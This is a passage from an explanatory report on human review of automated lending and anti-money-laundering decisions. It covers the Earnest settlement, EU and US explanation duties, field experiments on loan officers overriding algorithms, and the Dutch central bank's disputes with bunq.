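Human review did not ensure consistent treatment of applicants at Earnest. Its written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any exception to the model's recommendation, but in practice underwriters could override the model freely until 2018. They had five pages of factors to consider and no policy on how to weigh them. One underwriter, for example, might give a better rate to an applicant with a job at a leading law firm. Earnest had no set practice for recording exceptions, and applicants in similar financial circumstances sometimes got different results. The attorney general further alleged that Earnest had designed its model for new student loans, at least in part, to replicate the earlier refinancing decisions. If so, the underwriters' preferences continued to influence lending decisions after they could no longer override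 the model freely.

### What Earnest had to change

The settlement bars Earnest from using the Cohort Default Rate, school rank or the immigration rule, and from asking applicants for access to their social media accounts. Most of the terms concern governance. Earnest must set up an algorithmic oversight team with a named chair, and staff must be able to report suspected bias to it without retaliation. Earnest must also test its models and knockout rules for discriminatory effects every year and after certain events.

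Earnest must keep an inventory of its lending models that lists the algorithm, training data, parameters, dates of use and test results. For each application, it must keep the inputs, the model's prediction, how it used that prediction, the outcome and, if it made a loan, the repayment history. It must document every decision, by software or underwriter, and keep the record for four years. The settlement's rules on notices require interpretable models and a way to check that every reason given is accurate. Earnest has 180 days to review its own compliance, then 90 days to correct any problems it finds and 60 days to report to the attorney general, followed by three years of annual reports.

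These terms would be awkward for a self-learning system. The settlement gives a model update as an example of an event that may call for new discrimination testing. A model that updates every night would create such an event each time, and each update would also need a new inventory entry. The lender could automate the tests. It could also let the model learn in the background and release a new version once a quarter, but the system would then no longer be self-learning in the sense used here.

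### What counts as an explanation

The Court of Justice set the EU standard for explaining automated decisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract after an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) recounts that her credit score was good. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) adds that a court had already found that the agency failed to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The administrative court in Vienna then asked the Court of Justice how much information the agency owed her, and the Court answered in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (CJEU, 2025).

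The agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. The explanation must let her understand and challenge the decision, according to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). She must be able to tell which of her personal data the agency used and how, and a complex formula does not meet that standard, according to datenrecht.ch's summary of the ruling. A detailed description of every step does not meet it either. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

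The invented bank can do this with the logistic model from the first section. Suppose a typical approved borrower has an estimated default risk of 3.7%. The table compares an applicant with that borrower. The last column shows how much each difference adds to ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the left-hand side of the equation.

| Fact | Applicant | Typical borrower | Weight in the model | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
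| Missed payments in two years | 1 | 0 | 0.60 each | 0.60 |
| Existing debt | £14,000 | £8,000 | 0.05 per £1,000 | 0.30 |
| Yearly income | £26,000 | £34,000 | −0.02 per £1,000 | 0.16 |
| Years at current address | 1 | 5 | −0.03 per year | 0.12 |

The differences add up to 1.18, which raises her estimate from 3.7% to 11.1%. The software refuses anyone above 9%. A useful explanation would list the missed payment as the largest factor and her debt as the second. It would also give the estimates she would have had without the missed payment (6.4%) or with £5,000 less debt (8.9%). In either case the software would have sent her application to a reviewer.

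Giving an applicant the wrong reason for a refusal can harm her. Suppose the bank's menu had no entry for missed payments and an employee chose "insufficient income" instead. The applicant might spend a year finding a better job, but on a salary of £34,000 her estimate would still be 9.6% and the software would refuse her again. The missed payment, which may have been her phone company's mistake, would remain on her file.

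Decisions made with gradient boosting are harder to explain, because the effect of one fact depends on all the others and different explanation methods give the same fact different weight in the refusal. A bank that uses a simplified copy of the model to generate reasons may describe a procedure that it did not apply. Running the real model again with one fact changed and reporting the result is safer. This works for any model, but the bank has to choose which facts to vary, and it should choose ones the applicant can check or change.

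SCHUFA cited trade secrets when it refused to tell OQ how it weighted her data. After the 2025 ruling, a company can't refuse every request on that ground. If it believes an explanation would expose a trade secret, a data protection authority or a court has to weigh the company's interest against the applicant's in each case, datenrecht.ch explains. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes closed proceedings for this purpose. Companies have some reason for concern, since a competitor that collected enough explanations could estimate the weights. But an applicant needs only her own explanation, which reveals very little of the model.

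### Specific reasons under US law

American lenders have had to explain refusals for decades. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific, principal reasons for its decision. It can put them in the refusal notice or tell the applicant how to ask for them. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach the required score is too vague. The duty applies whether software or an employee made the decision, so the question that divided the parties in the SCHUFA case hardly arises.

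The federal rules on discrimination have changed since the Earnest settlement. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, published a rule that removes the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a lender could be liable for a practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group, even without intending to discriminate. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts credit programmes aimed at disadvantaged groups. It took effect on 21 July, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). None of the three changes concerns the duty to give reasons.

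The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued the CFPB on 27 May. They argue in their complaint (NFHA, 2026) that the new rule breaks with fifty years of consistent law. They did not ask the judge to suspend it while the case is pending, and the parties will file arguments into January 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). The rule therefore stays in force for now.

The CFPB's final rule would weaken part of the attorney general's case against Earnest if she brought it today. She alleged that Earnest's use of the Cohort Default Rate violated the federal act through its effects, and that it was also an unfair practice under state law. Only the state claim would still be straightforward. The CFPB notes that state laws on such effects are unchanged, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026). The allegations about inaccurate notices would be unaffected.

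### The new European right to human review

From 20 November 2026, the EU's second Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) gives consumers a right to human review specific to credit. Article 18(8), as reproduced on the legal website Lawplayer, covers any creditworthiness assessment that "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". The consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give her own point of view and request a review of both the assessment and the lending decision. The lender must also tell her that she has this right, according to Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II*.

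The word "involves" makes the right much broader than the one in Article 22 GDPR. A lender can avoid Article 22 by having a clerk play a real part in each decision, but the directive still applies if software helped to assess the applicant. If the invented bank were in the EU, the right would cover the 2,500 applicants whom the software refuses each month and those whom a reviewer refuses after a referral.

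| | GDPR | Consumer Credit Directive | US credit law |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Software alone decides | Software plays a part in assessing creditworthiness | The lender refuses credit, by any method |
| What the applicant learns | Which data the lender used and how | How it assessed her, including the logic and risks | The specific principal reasons |
| Human review | Yes, if the lender relies on contract or consent | Yes, on request | No general right |

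Article 18(7) of the directive protects borrowers whose loans were approved by mistake. A lender may not later cancel a loan, or change it to the borrower's disadvantage, because it assessed her creditworthiness incorrectly, unless she knowingly withheld or falsified information. If the invented bank's software treats monthly pay as weekly pay and approves too many people, the bank has to honour their loan agreements.

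Member states had until 20 November 2025 to write the directive into national law, and it is hard to establish how many have done so. A directive binds private lenders only through national legislation, so a refused applicant in a country that is late may have to rely on the GDPR alone.

### A review from request to answer

The German fines, the Earnest settlement and the new directive together imply a fairly complete procedure for review on request. If 100 of the 2,500 applicants the software refuses each month ask for a review, and each review takes an hour, the work would take 100 hours, or most of one reviewer's month. At £30 an hour, the reviews would cost the bank £36,000 a year, far less than either German company paid in fines.

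Banks could miss many requests at intake, the first step. The applicant with the 11.1% estimate may write "I don't understand this, I earn a decent salary" in a chat window, without mentioning the GDPR or using the word "review". A help desk that works from templates will send her a page about credit scoring, much as the Berlin bank did. Staff should treat any question about the reasons for a refusal as a request for an explanation and offer a review at the same time. They should also record the date the question arrives, since the GDPR generally gives the bank one month to respond.

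Someone then assembles the file, which should contain the data exactly as the software read them, the outside sources, the estimate, any policy rule that applied, the cut-offs in force that day and the version of the model. Recording the version is essential with a self-learning system, because the version that refused her may have been overwritten by the time she writes. If the reviewer runs her data through today's version, the bank will explain a procedure that it did not apply. The automatic recalibration described earlier moved one applicant's estimate from 7.5% to 9.3% overnight, so she was refused on Tuesday when she would have been referred on Monday. A list of her own weak points would be accurate but would omit the recalibration.

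The applicant should get the explanation before the review begins, because otherwise she has to guess what to argue against. In this case she learns about the missed payment, replies that her phone company charged her for a contract she had cancelled, and attaches the company's letter of apology. The reviewer can accept most evidence of this kind, but some needs care, such as a hospital letter explaining a missed payment, which contains health data. According to the European Parliament's summary of the directive, the information a lender needs for its assessment does not include such special categories of data. Social networks are also ruled out as an outside source, so a reviewer shouldn't look the applicant up online.

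The reviewer must be able to change the result, even when a refusal came from a policy rule rather than the score. If she can only check whether the software followed its instructions, she can't correct a refusal caused by wrong instructions. But the Earnest case is a warning against open-ended discretion. The bank can limit her to written grounds, for example that the data were wrong, that the customer has supplied a relevant fact the model lacked, or that the bank misapplied its own rule. It should also set a loan amount above which a second person has to agree. There is experimental evidence on whether reviewers use such powers well.

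In this case, the reviewer removes the missed payment and runs the original version again. The estimate falls to 6.4%, which is inside the referral band, so she judges the application as she would any referred case and approves it. If she had upheld the refusal, her answer would have had to give the actual reasons and respond to the letter. If a standard list lacks the right reason, she should write it herself and have the list corrected.

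In the log, she records the request, the evidence, the outcome, the reason for it, the time taken and the model version. Once a month, the model's owners check the log for recurring causes. If three people in one month had false entries from the same phone company on their files, the owners should search for everyone else the bank refused on that basis, since most of them will never have asked for a review.

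The owners should treat a reversal as a reason to investigate, and should not simply feed the reviewers' decisions back into the model as correct answers. Earnest's new student loan model allegedly inherited arbitrary human judgements in much this way. The borrower's later repayment is better evidence of whether the reviewer was right, although it takes a year or more to become available.

### Measuring the review

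The time the bank takes to answer a review request is the easiest measure. A late reversal may be of little use to an applicant who has since borrowed the money elsewhere at a higher rate. An average can hide a few applicants who wait for months, so the bank should also report how long the slowest tenth of reviews take. Repeated causes are more informative than response times. If the same false entry appears in the log in March and again in June, the reviewers are catching the error but the model's owners haven't fixed its cause. The share of refused applicants who ask for a review is also worth tracking, since a sudden fall may mean only that someone has moved the link on the website.

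The overturn rate, meaning the share of reviews that change the result, gets the most attention and is the hardest to interpret. Suppose two banks each review 100 refusals and overturn two, so both report an overturn rate of 2%. At Bank A, only two refusals were wrong, and the reviewers found both. At Bank B, 20 were wrong, and the reviewers missed 18.

The overturn rate is *o* = *wd* + (1 − *w*)*f*, where *w* is the share of reviewed refusals that were wrong, *d* is the share of wrong refusals that reviewers overturn, and *f* is the share of correct refusals that they overturn by mistake. The bank observes only *o*, so a high rate is also ambiguous, because it may come from a poor model or from lenient reviewers.

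A bank can estimate *d* by slipping test files with known errors into the reviewers' queue. If reviewers almost never overturn a correct refusal, *w* is roughly *o* / *d*. If Bank A's reviewers catch 19 of 20 test errors and Bank B's catch two, *w* is about 2% at Bank A and 20% at Bank B, even though *o* is the same at both. The test files have to look like ordinary ones, or reviewers will check them more carefully than the rest. Two reversals in 100 reviews are compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%, so a fall from four reversals to two is probably due to chance.

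Even a well-tested overturn rate covers only the applicants who asked for a review. Some applicants with strong cases give up after the first refusal, and others can't tell from a vague notice that they have a case. The man in Berlin persisted because he knew that his SCHUFA score and income were good. To learn about applicants who don't ask, the bank can give reviewers a random sample of uncontested refusals, without showing them the software's answers, and compare their decisions with the software's.

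## Experiments with lenders who can overrule an algorithm

Human review helps refused applicants only if the reviewer makes better decisions than the software. Experiments with lenders suggest this happens mostly when the reviewer has information the software lacks. Reviewers who work from the same data tend to do no better than the software, and can add their own biases.

### Advice from a biased system

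The EU's AI Act relies partly on human oversight to prevent discrimination. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's scientific service, tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports the study in full. A shorter conference paper by the same team, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes the method.

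In February 2023 the researchers recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as "applicants". For the lending task, each applicant received 100 units of experimental money, worth €4.30, and invested it in a project that always returned 300. Applicants then chose how much to give back to the lender, and gave back 108 on average. For the hiring task, applicants added up numbers for five minutes.

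The team trained models on these results to predict who would do well. A "generic" model used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score. It favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality.

That summer, 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in the two countries each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. The researchers randomly gave 460 of them no advice, 474 the fair model's advice and 477 the generic model's. They told those who received advice which kind of model it came from, and warned the generic model's users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Each professional's pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had behaved.

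The professionals followed the fair model no more often than the discriminatory one, and they followed neither very often. Even when a model rated one applicant clearly higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the advice.

The advice still affected who was chosen. Without it, participants favoured women over men. The fair model removed this preference, and the generic model led participants to favour men. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair model did not remove the bias by nationality. Participants' own preferences had as much influence with advice as without it.

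EU Policy Lab (2025), the JRC unit behind the study, concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that conclusion, but reviewers ignored the algorithm much of the time, so it does not show blind obedience. It also differs considerably from real lending, because returning experimental money is not the same as repaying a loan, and a bank decides on each applicant separately instead of choosing between two. The reviewers also had no information about the applicants beyond what the generic model had already used, so they could add little except their own preferences.

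### What the reviewer knows and the model doesn't

In an older field experiment, the humans had private information that the algorithm lacked. Costello, Down and Mehta (*Machine + Man*, 2019; published in a journal in 2020 as *Machine plus man*) studied 428 suppliers that let business customers pay later. The suppliers used the Credit2B platform, whose neural network scored each customer and recommended a credit limit. From 30 November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the suppliers could move a slider to raise or lower the recommended limit, while the other half saw only the fixed number.

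Over the following months, suppliers with the slider increased their departures from the recommendations by 18% more than those without it. Their default rate also fell by 13% more, though a "default" meant only a payment up to 30 days late. The whole improvement came from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model probably had little data. The slider made no measurable difference for listed companies or for private ones that used social media.

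The slider made results worse for customers that many suppliers were competing for. Orders also grew 68% more at suppliers with the slider than at the others, so some suppliers may have accepted late payments to win sales.

This is decent evidence that discretion can help, but it covers only two months of outcomes. The researchers did not register their subgroups in advance, and Costello sat on the platform's advisory board. Suppliers without the slider also had some freedom to depart from the recommendation, so the experiment compares more discretion with less. A supplier that visits a customer's premises and sees its orders knows far more about that customer than a bank employee who reads a loan application.

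Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) compared people directly with software in *Rise of the Machines*. A large American car lender introduced automated underwriting in 2013 and ran it alongside its human underwriters. According to the researchers' 2021 presentation of the paper, the lender randomly assigned each application to one or the other, and about two million applications led to some 140,000 loans.

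The profit margin on the software's loans was 10.2% higher than on the underwriters' loans, a rise of 2.7 percentage points from 26.4%. The default rate was 6.8% lower, a drop of 1.6 points. Interest rates on the software's loans were also 0.44 points higher, so some of the extra profit came from borrowers who paid more. The software replaced the underwriters and nobody reviewed its decisions, so the experiment can't show what underwriters would have achieved by checking them.

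The underwriters and the software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the underwriters did much worse on risky and complex ones. In the slider experiment, by contrast, people helped most with the customers who were hardest to assess. The results probably differ because the cases were hard for different reasons. The suppliers knew things about obscure companies that were missing from the model's data, while the car lender's underwriters had to combine many recorded facts, which software does better.

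HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute whose staff co-wrote Züger, Mahlow and colleagues' *Crediting Humans* (2025), calls human judgement indispensable in ambiguous credit cases. That seems right only if the reviewer can get information that isn't in the file. In the invented bank's referral band, one applicant may have an estimate of 6% because her credit file is nearly empty, and a reviewer can ask her for payslips. Another may have a long, complete file with both good and bad signs. A reviewer who only rereads that file will probably judge it less accurately than the model does.

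Software can also lose its advantage when past data become a poor guide to the future. Khoei notes that lenders differ widely in how far they automate car loans, and tries to explain why by examining how automated underwriting performed when the Covid-19 pandemic made borrowers' data less reliable.

### Targets, blame and fatigue

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. From 2021 to mid-2023, its software made the lending decisions without human review. Regulators then capped interest rates. The software could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover the risk, and it refused so many of them that the company hired loan officers to make the final decisions. An officer sees the software's recommendation, meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who handled the application,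 and then decides.

The officers often overruled the software, which had recommended refusing 61% of the approved loans from 2024 that the researchers analysed. On average, the officers also lent 27% more than the software suggested, charged 14.5% interest instead of 18.2%, and allowed about 25 months for repayment instead of 17.

The officers' changes to the software's recommendations increased estimated profit on 52% of loans, but the average effect was a loss of about 0.5% of the amount lent, because of large losses on a few loans. The researchers estimated what the software would have earned by applying its recommended amount and interest rate to the borrower's actual repayments, even for loans it would have refused, so the average doesn't show whether the company is better off with its officers. The company also did not assign cases at random, and the data cover only approved loans.

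In the study, loan officers contributed more when their notes contained facts the software lacked, such as a promise by the borrower's son to help pay the interest. They contributed less when they had a personal connection to the borrower, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and late on Fridays, when weekly targets were due. They also made worse decisions when they didn't know the borrower's industry, during the busiest hours of the day, and in the half hour before dinner.

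In July 2024 the company began to count defaults explicitly when it evaluated officers. After that, private information helped more and most conflicts of interest did less damage. But complexity and fatigue did more damage, perhaps because the officers had to think harder about each case.

The American car lender had a similar problem with incentives. It placed restrictions on high-risk borrowers who wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value. Underwriters competing with other lenders for business accepted riskier borrowers at lower interest rates just below that limit. After three years, the software's loans in that range had a default rate eight percentage points below the underwriters'.

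Incentives can also make reviewers too cautious. Suppose the invented bank's software estimates a 7% chance that an applicant will default and recommends refusal, but the reviewer has learned enough to put the chance at 5%. The bank breaks even at 6%, so it could expect to earn £100 by approving him. A reviewer who worries about blame will still agree with the software, because if she approves him and he defaults, she will be on record as having overruled it, whereas if she refuses him, nobody will find out that he would have repaid.

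None of these studies measured fear of blame itself, so the evidence for this mechanism is indirect. Some of the suppliers that Costello and colleagues studied needed senior approval to depart from a recommendation, and departures increased once the slider made them easier.

### When an override helps

How often reviewers disagree with an algorithm doesn't show whether they override the right cases. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, ran a field experiment in which some loan evaluators could see the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation and others could not. Lu described the results in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). Too much disagreement made decisions worse. Evaluators who saw the factors did not disagree much more often, but their overrides were more selective and more effective. They did best when they noticed that the algorithm's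 reasons were inconsistent, for example, if it counted a long record of repaid loans against an applicant.

An invented example shows how the same number of overrides can help or harm. Suppose the software gets 100 of 1,000 recommendations wrong.

| | Reviewers see only the recommendation | Reviewers also see the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Correct recommendations overturned | 45 of 900 | 25 of 900 |
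| Total overrides | 85 | 85 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 105 | 65 |

Without the reasons, the reviewers add more errors than they correct. In general, review reduces the number of errors only if *wd* > (1 − *w*)*f*, where *w* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *d* is the share of those that reviewers correct, and *f* is the share of correct recommendations they overturn. If the software is wrong 10% of the time, *d* must be more than nine times *f*, and if it is wrong 2% of the time, more than 49 times *f*. The formula counts all errors equally, although a default costs the invented bank nearly 16 times as much as refusing someone who would have repaid.

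A better model is harder for reviewers to improve on, and it may also make them less attentive. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* argues that people have less reason to make an effort as a system improves, so people working with a very good system can get worse results than people working with a weaker one. Its experiment tested this with 181 recruiters, who each reviewed 44 CVs. The argument is plausible for lending too, but the experiment did not involve credit staff, and the low adherence in the JRC experiment shows that people do not always defer to a system.

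According to Lu, seeing the reasons reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing risky approvals, although the interview gives no effect sizes. *1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) reports a compatible result from an Asian microloan company, where evaluators made the best decisions when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations. Their decisions also showed less gender bias. Lu and Zhang worked on both studies, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

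The JRC's participants saw a grade for each of an applicant's characteristics. These grades are also a kind of explanation, but they did not lead participants to follow the better advice or stop discriminating. Explanations probably work better for evaluators who handle real loans every day than for people making 12 choices with no feedback.

Most of these experiments tested people reviewing scores and recommendations. There is still little evidence on how well credit staff check text written by language models. The experiment at the Chinese lender comes closest to testing this, because the lender's system uses language models for part of its analysis and gives each officer a due-diligence report. But Chen and colleagues measured profit, which doesn't show how often officers noticed false statements in the reports.

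### Refused loans leave no record

A bank can check whether its reviewers help by comparing their decisions with what borrowers later did, but only for half of the possible combinations.

| Software recommends | Reviewer decides | Does the bank observe repayment? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Approval | Yes |
| Refusal | Approval | Yes |
| Approval | Refusal | No |
| Refusal | Refusal | No |

The bank can therefore check directly whether reviewers are too generous, but not whether they are too strict. Borrowers whom reviewers approve against the software's advice will usually default more often than those whom both would approve, because the software had already identified them as riskier. To judge whether reviewers are too generous, the bank should compare these borrowers' default rate with the software's estimate for them and with the break-even rate.

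Suppose reviewers approve 150 applicants whom the software would have refused, and whose estimated default rate averages 7.5%. If six of them default (4%), the reviewers chose good customers. If 12 default (8%), the overrides appear to have lost money. But 12 defaults in 150 loans are consistent with a long-run rate of about 4% to 14%, so the bank will need many more loans before it can blame the reviewers. The bank can make this comparison without relying on other lenders' experiments, because it uses the bank's own results.

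The bank can learn about refusals by assigning files to reviewers at random and comparing strict reviewers with lenient ones. Suppose a strict reviewer approves 500 of 1,000 applicants and 20 default, while a lenient one approves 600 of 1,000 similar applicants and 25 default. The 100 additional approvals brought five additional defaults. This 5% default rate is below the break-even rate, so the strict reviewer is turning away profitable customers. This conclusion assumes that the lenient reviewer would approve everyone the strict one does, and the comparison doesn't measure the default risk of applicants whom both refuse.

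The only direct test for those applicants is to lend to a random sample of them. If their average default risk is 11%, the bank expects to lose £500 on each loan, or £25,000 on 50 loans. Some borrowers would also end up with debts they can't repay. Smaller loans would reduce both the bank's losses and these debts. A cheaper method is to ask a credit reference agency whether refused applicants repaid other lenders, but those loans may have had different amounts and interest rates.

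### Designing the review

Showing reviewers the model's reasons has the best experimental support of any change a bank could make to its review process, although the two studies behind it have limits.

Asking reviewers to judge a file before they see the score has much weaker support. It is meant to stop them from simply adopting the score as their own view. This fits Dell'Acqua's argument about effort, but none of the lending experiments described here tested whether the order matters. It also takes longer, because the reviewer must look at the file again after seeing the score and the reasons. The bank could start with one referred file in ten, or 150 a month, and record how often reviewers change their minds. If they nearly always move towards the score, even when it is wrong, they are deferring to it.

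A bank can use test files with known errors to interpret its overturn rate and to show when the software is wrong. The files are a sound way to measure reviewers' attention, although these experiments do not show whether they also improve it. The errors should be factual, such as a false debt or a misread salary, because nobody knows for certain who will repay. The set must also include files the software handled correctly, or a reviewer who overturned everything would get a perfect score.

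Many banks ask reviewers for a written reason only when they override the software, which makes agreeing faster. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend giving users ways to justify overrides, and the professionals they interviewed wanted clearer guidance on when to override. Requiring a reason for agreement as well would remove the difference in effort. At two minutes a file, this would take the invented bank's reviewers 50 hours a month, a tenth of their present review time. In the Chinese data, longer notes were associated with better results, but officers may write more when they know more. Compulsory notes could also easily turn into stock phrases.

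Moderate evidence from the same company supports limiting caseloads. Working while tired reduced the officers' contribution by roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of the amount lent. Complex cases, including those from industries the officers didn't know, reduced it by about 0.7% to 1.4%. Assigning reviewers the kinds of cases they understand may therefore help more than capping their caseloads, though a bank that doubles its referrals without hiring anyone will probably need a cap as well.

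### What review costs

The consultancy McKinsey has estimated that human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of the variable running cost of a bank's AI customer-service agent. Tokens, the units of text for which model suppliers charge, make up 20 to 25%. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece in The Business Times by Wei You Pan of the software company MongoDB, cites these figures without explaining how McKinsey calculated them. If the figures are roughly right, halving the price of tokens would cut the running cost by only 10 to 12.5%, and oversight would then make up a larger share of it.

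Review can be good value even when it accounts for a large share of the cost, because its value depends on what an error costs. At £30 an hour, the invented bank spends £15,000 a month on its reviewers, or £10 for each referred application. Suppose 100 applicants have an estimated risk of 6%, at which the bank expects to break even, but half really have a risk of 3% and half a risk of 9%. A reviewer who identified and approved only the safer half would earn the bank an expected £15,000 for £1,000 of her time. If she approved 50 people, she would cover her cost as long as at least 27 of them came from the safer half.

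Bad review costs much more than the reviewer's time. If it lost a bank an average of 0.5% of the amount lent, as it did at the Chinese company, the loss on a £10,000 loan would be £50, five times what the bank pays for the review.

Human review may also be valuable even when it doesn't improve decisions. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank that gave customers investment advice either from AI alone or from AI with a human banker who had the final say. The banker's involvement did not reduce the quality of the advice, and customers were more likely to follow it, especially when the decision was risky. In this case they benefited financially. But customers might trust a banker just as much if she approved bad advice without reading it, so their trust isn't evidence that a bank's reviewers are doing their job.

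## bunq against the Dutch central bank: reviewing money-laundering and fraud alerts

Banks also use software to find payments that may involve money laundering or fraud, and employees then review what it flags. bunq, a Dutch bank that operates through an app, has had two disputes with De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, over this work. In 2022 a tribunal largely accepted how bunq used data analysis to screen customers. In 2025 DNB fined bunq because it judged that the bank's analysts had barely examined many of the alerts.

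### The 2022 ruling

Dutch law requires a bank to establish the purpose and intended nature of its relationship with each customer. Most banks ask customers directly, but bunq instead assigned new retail customers a "regular user profile". Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence* lists some of the profile's limits: an age between 18 and 60, up to 150 payments a month and a balance of no more than €10,000. bunq had built the profile using data analysis and AI and regarded customers who fitted it as low-risk. It continuously checked whether they still fitted and asked questions only when they did not, according to Bird & Bird's *New technologies in customer due diligence and transaction monitoring*.

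In July 2019 DNB formally instructed bunq to change its methods. According to the IT magazine Computable, DNB wanted bunq to question every new customer explicitly. DNB argued that bunq was only assuming what an account was for and would find out later from the transactions. It also argued that a bank can't recognise unusual behaviour if almost all its retail customers have the same profile.

The Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for economic administrative law, rejected these arguments on 18 October 2022. The law requires a bank to know enough to assess a customer's risk but does not specify how the bank must find this out, so a reasoned assumption could be enough for an ordinary account. The tribunal also rejected DNB's criticism of the monitoring, because it depended on DNB's criticism of the profile. For existing corporate customers, bunq could rely on information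 it already held.

DNB won on other points. The tribunal agreed that bunq had not properly investigated where customers' money came from and had broken the rules on politically exposed persons, such as ministers, whose office makes them a target for bribery. DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) adds that bunq had failed to establish who ultimately owned or controlled some of its customers.

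bunq (2022) celebrated a "historic" victory for modern technology. That is fair as far as screening goes, but the tribunal found only that DNB had not substantiated some of its accusations. It did not find that bunq's models were good at catching money launderers. The ruling on the source of funds also limited what bunq could leave to data: if a customer's payslip doesn't match the size of her transactions, the bank has to ask more questions.

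### The 2025 fine

On 6 May 2025 DNB fined bunq €2.6 million for inadequate monitoring between January 2021 and May 2022, a period that ended before the tribunal ruled. DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025) states that the fine is based on the files of four high-risk customers. DNB examined 36 files in all and found the monitoring insufficient in 24, according to its decision on bunq's objection, *Beslissing op bezwaar* (2025).

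One of the four customers traded in flowers and plants. When it opened its account, the company told bunq to expect €20,000 to €40,000 of transactions a month and none with foreign companies. Millions of euros then passed through the account, and much of the incoming money came from Russia and Belarus. The company said it bought flowers in Ecuador, Kenya, Israel and Colombia, but it made no payments there. bunq's software generated a very large number of alerts, and analysts closed some of those on incoming payments with the note that the customer used the account for "regular business expenses", although incoming payments are not expenses. During the period DNB examined, bunq reported none of the company's transactions to the Financial Intelligence Unit (FIU), the authority that collects reports of unusual transactions.

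In one of the other files, the software produced no alerts for a young customer despite a striking pattern of transactions. In another, bunq reported one round-sum payment to the FIU but not a similar one involving the same counterparty, and did not record why.

bunq replied that its analysts had reviewed every alert, often in batches, and had picked their reasons for closing alerts from a fixed list to keep decisions uniform. It complained that DNB had spent months on four files while its analysts had to handle thousands, and that a bank is not a detective agency. It also said that no monitoring system catches everything, and that a bank can reduce missed cases only by accepting more false alarms.

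DNB accepted that no system catches everything, but said that the quality of the reviews mattered more than the number of alerts bunq had opened. The batch records that bunq produced in 2025 did not help its case, because their alert numbers didn't match those in its earlier records and some batches had no recorded explanation. DNB also expected analysts to consider the customer as a whole, which would have let them notice suspicious payments that the software had missed.

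The four files are good evidence of poor reviews, but not of how well bunq handled ordinary customers, because DNB looked for high-risk ones. To help choose retail customers' files, DNB had used a machine-learning method called an isolation forest, which picks out unusual cases. bunq, which had defended its own use of AI in court, objected that the method could be biased and opaque. DNB answered that the model only suggested which files deserved attention, and that its supervisors made the selection. A bank can defend its own detection model in the same way, but only if its analysts properly examine the cases the model flags.

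DNB rejected bunq's objection in October 2025, and bunq appealed to a court the following month. DNB has since taken similar action against other firms. On 6 July 2026 it fined ABN AMRO, one of the largest Dutch banks, €8.5 million for structural shortcomings in monitoring some of its high-risk customers (DNB, 2026). That month it also announced a €2.65 million fine on the payment company CCV, whose monitoring system had not worked properly for a long time and whose staff had not sufficiently investigated its alerts (DNB, 2026).

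### From an alert to a closed account

A typical alert process has six steps, although banks differ in how much of it they automate.

| Step | Who usually acts | Possible harm before a person looks |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software applies fixed rules and a model to each payment | An alert alone does no harm, but the software may also block the payment |
| Ranking | Software orders the alerts by estimated risk | A low-ranked alert waits or closes unread, and a real fraud continues |
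| First review | An analyst closes the alert or passes it on | A blocked payment stays blocked while the alert is in the queue |
| Investigation | An analyst studies the account and may question the customer | None from this step, but earlier blocks may continue |
| Report to the FIU | A compliance officer decides | None, if a person decides |
| Restriction or closure | An employee, or software in urgent fraud cases | If software acts, the customer may be unable to pay rent or use her wages |

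A Dutch bank must report a transaction to the FIU as soon as the first handler or a compliance officer has judged that it may involve money laundering, according to Affourtit, in *Voorzieningenrechter Rechtbank Rotterdam*. The bank may not tell the customer about the report, so he cannot correct a misunderstanding at that stage.

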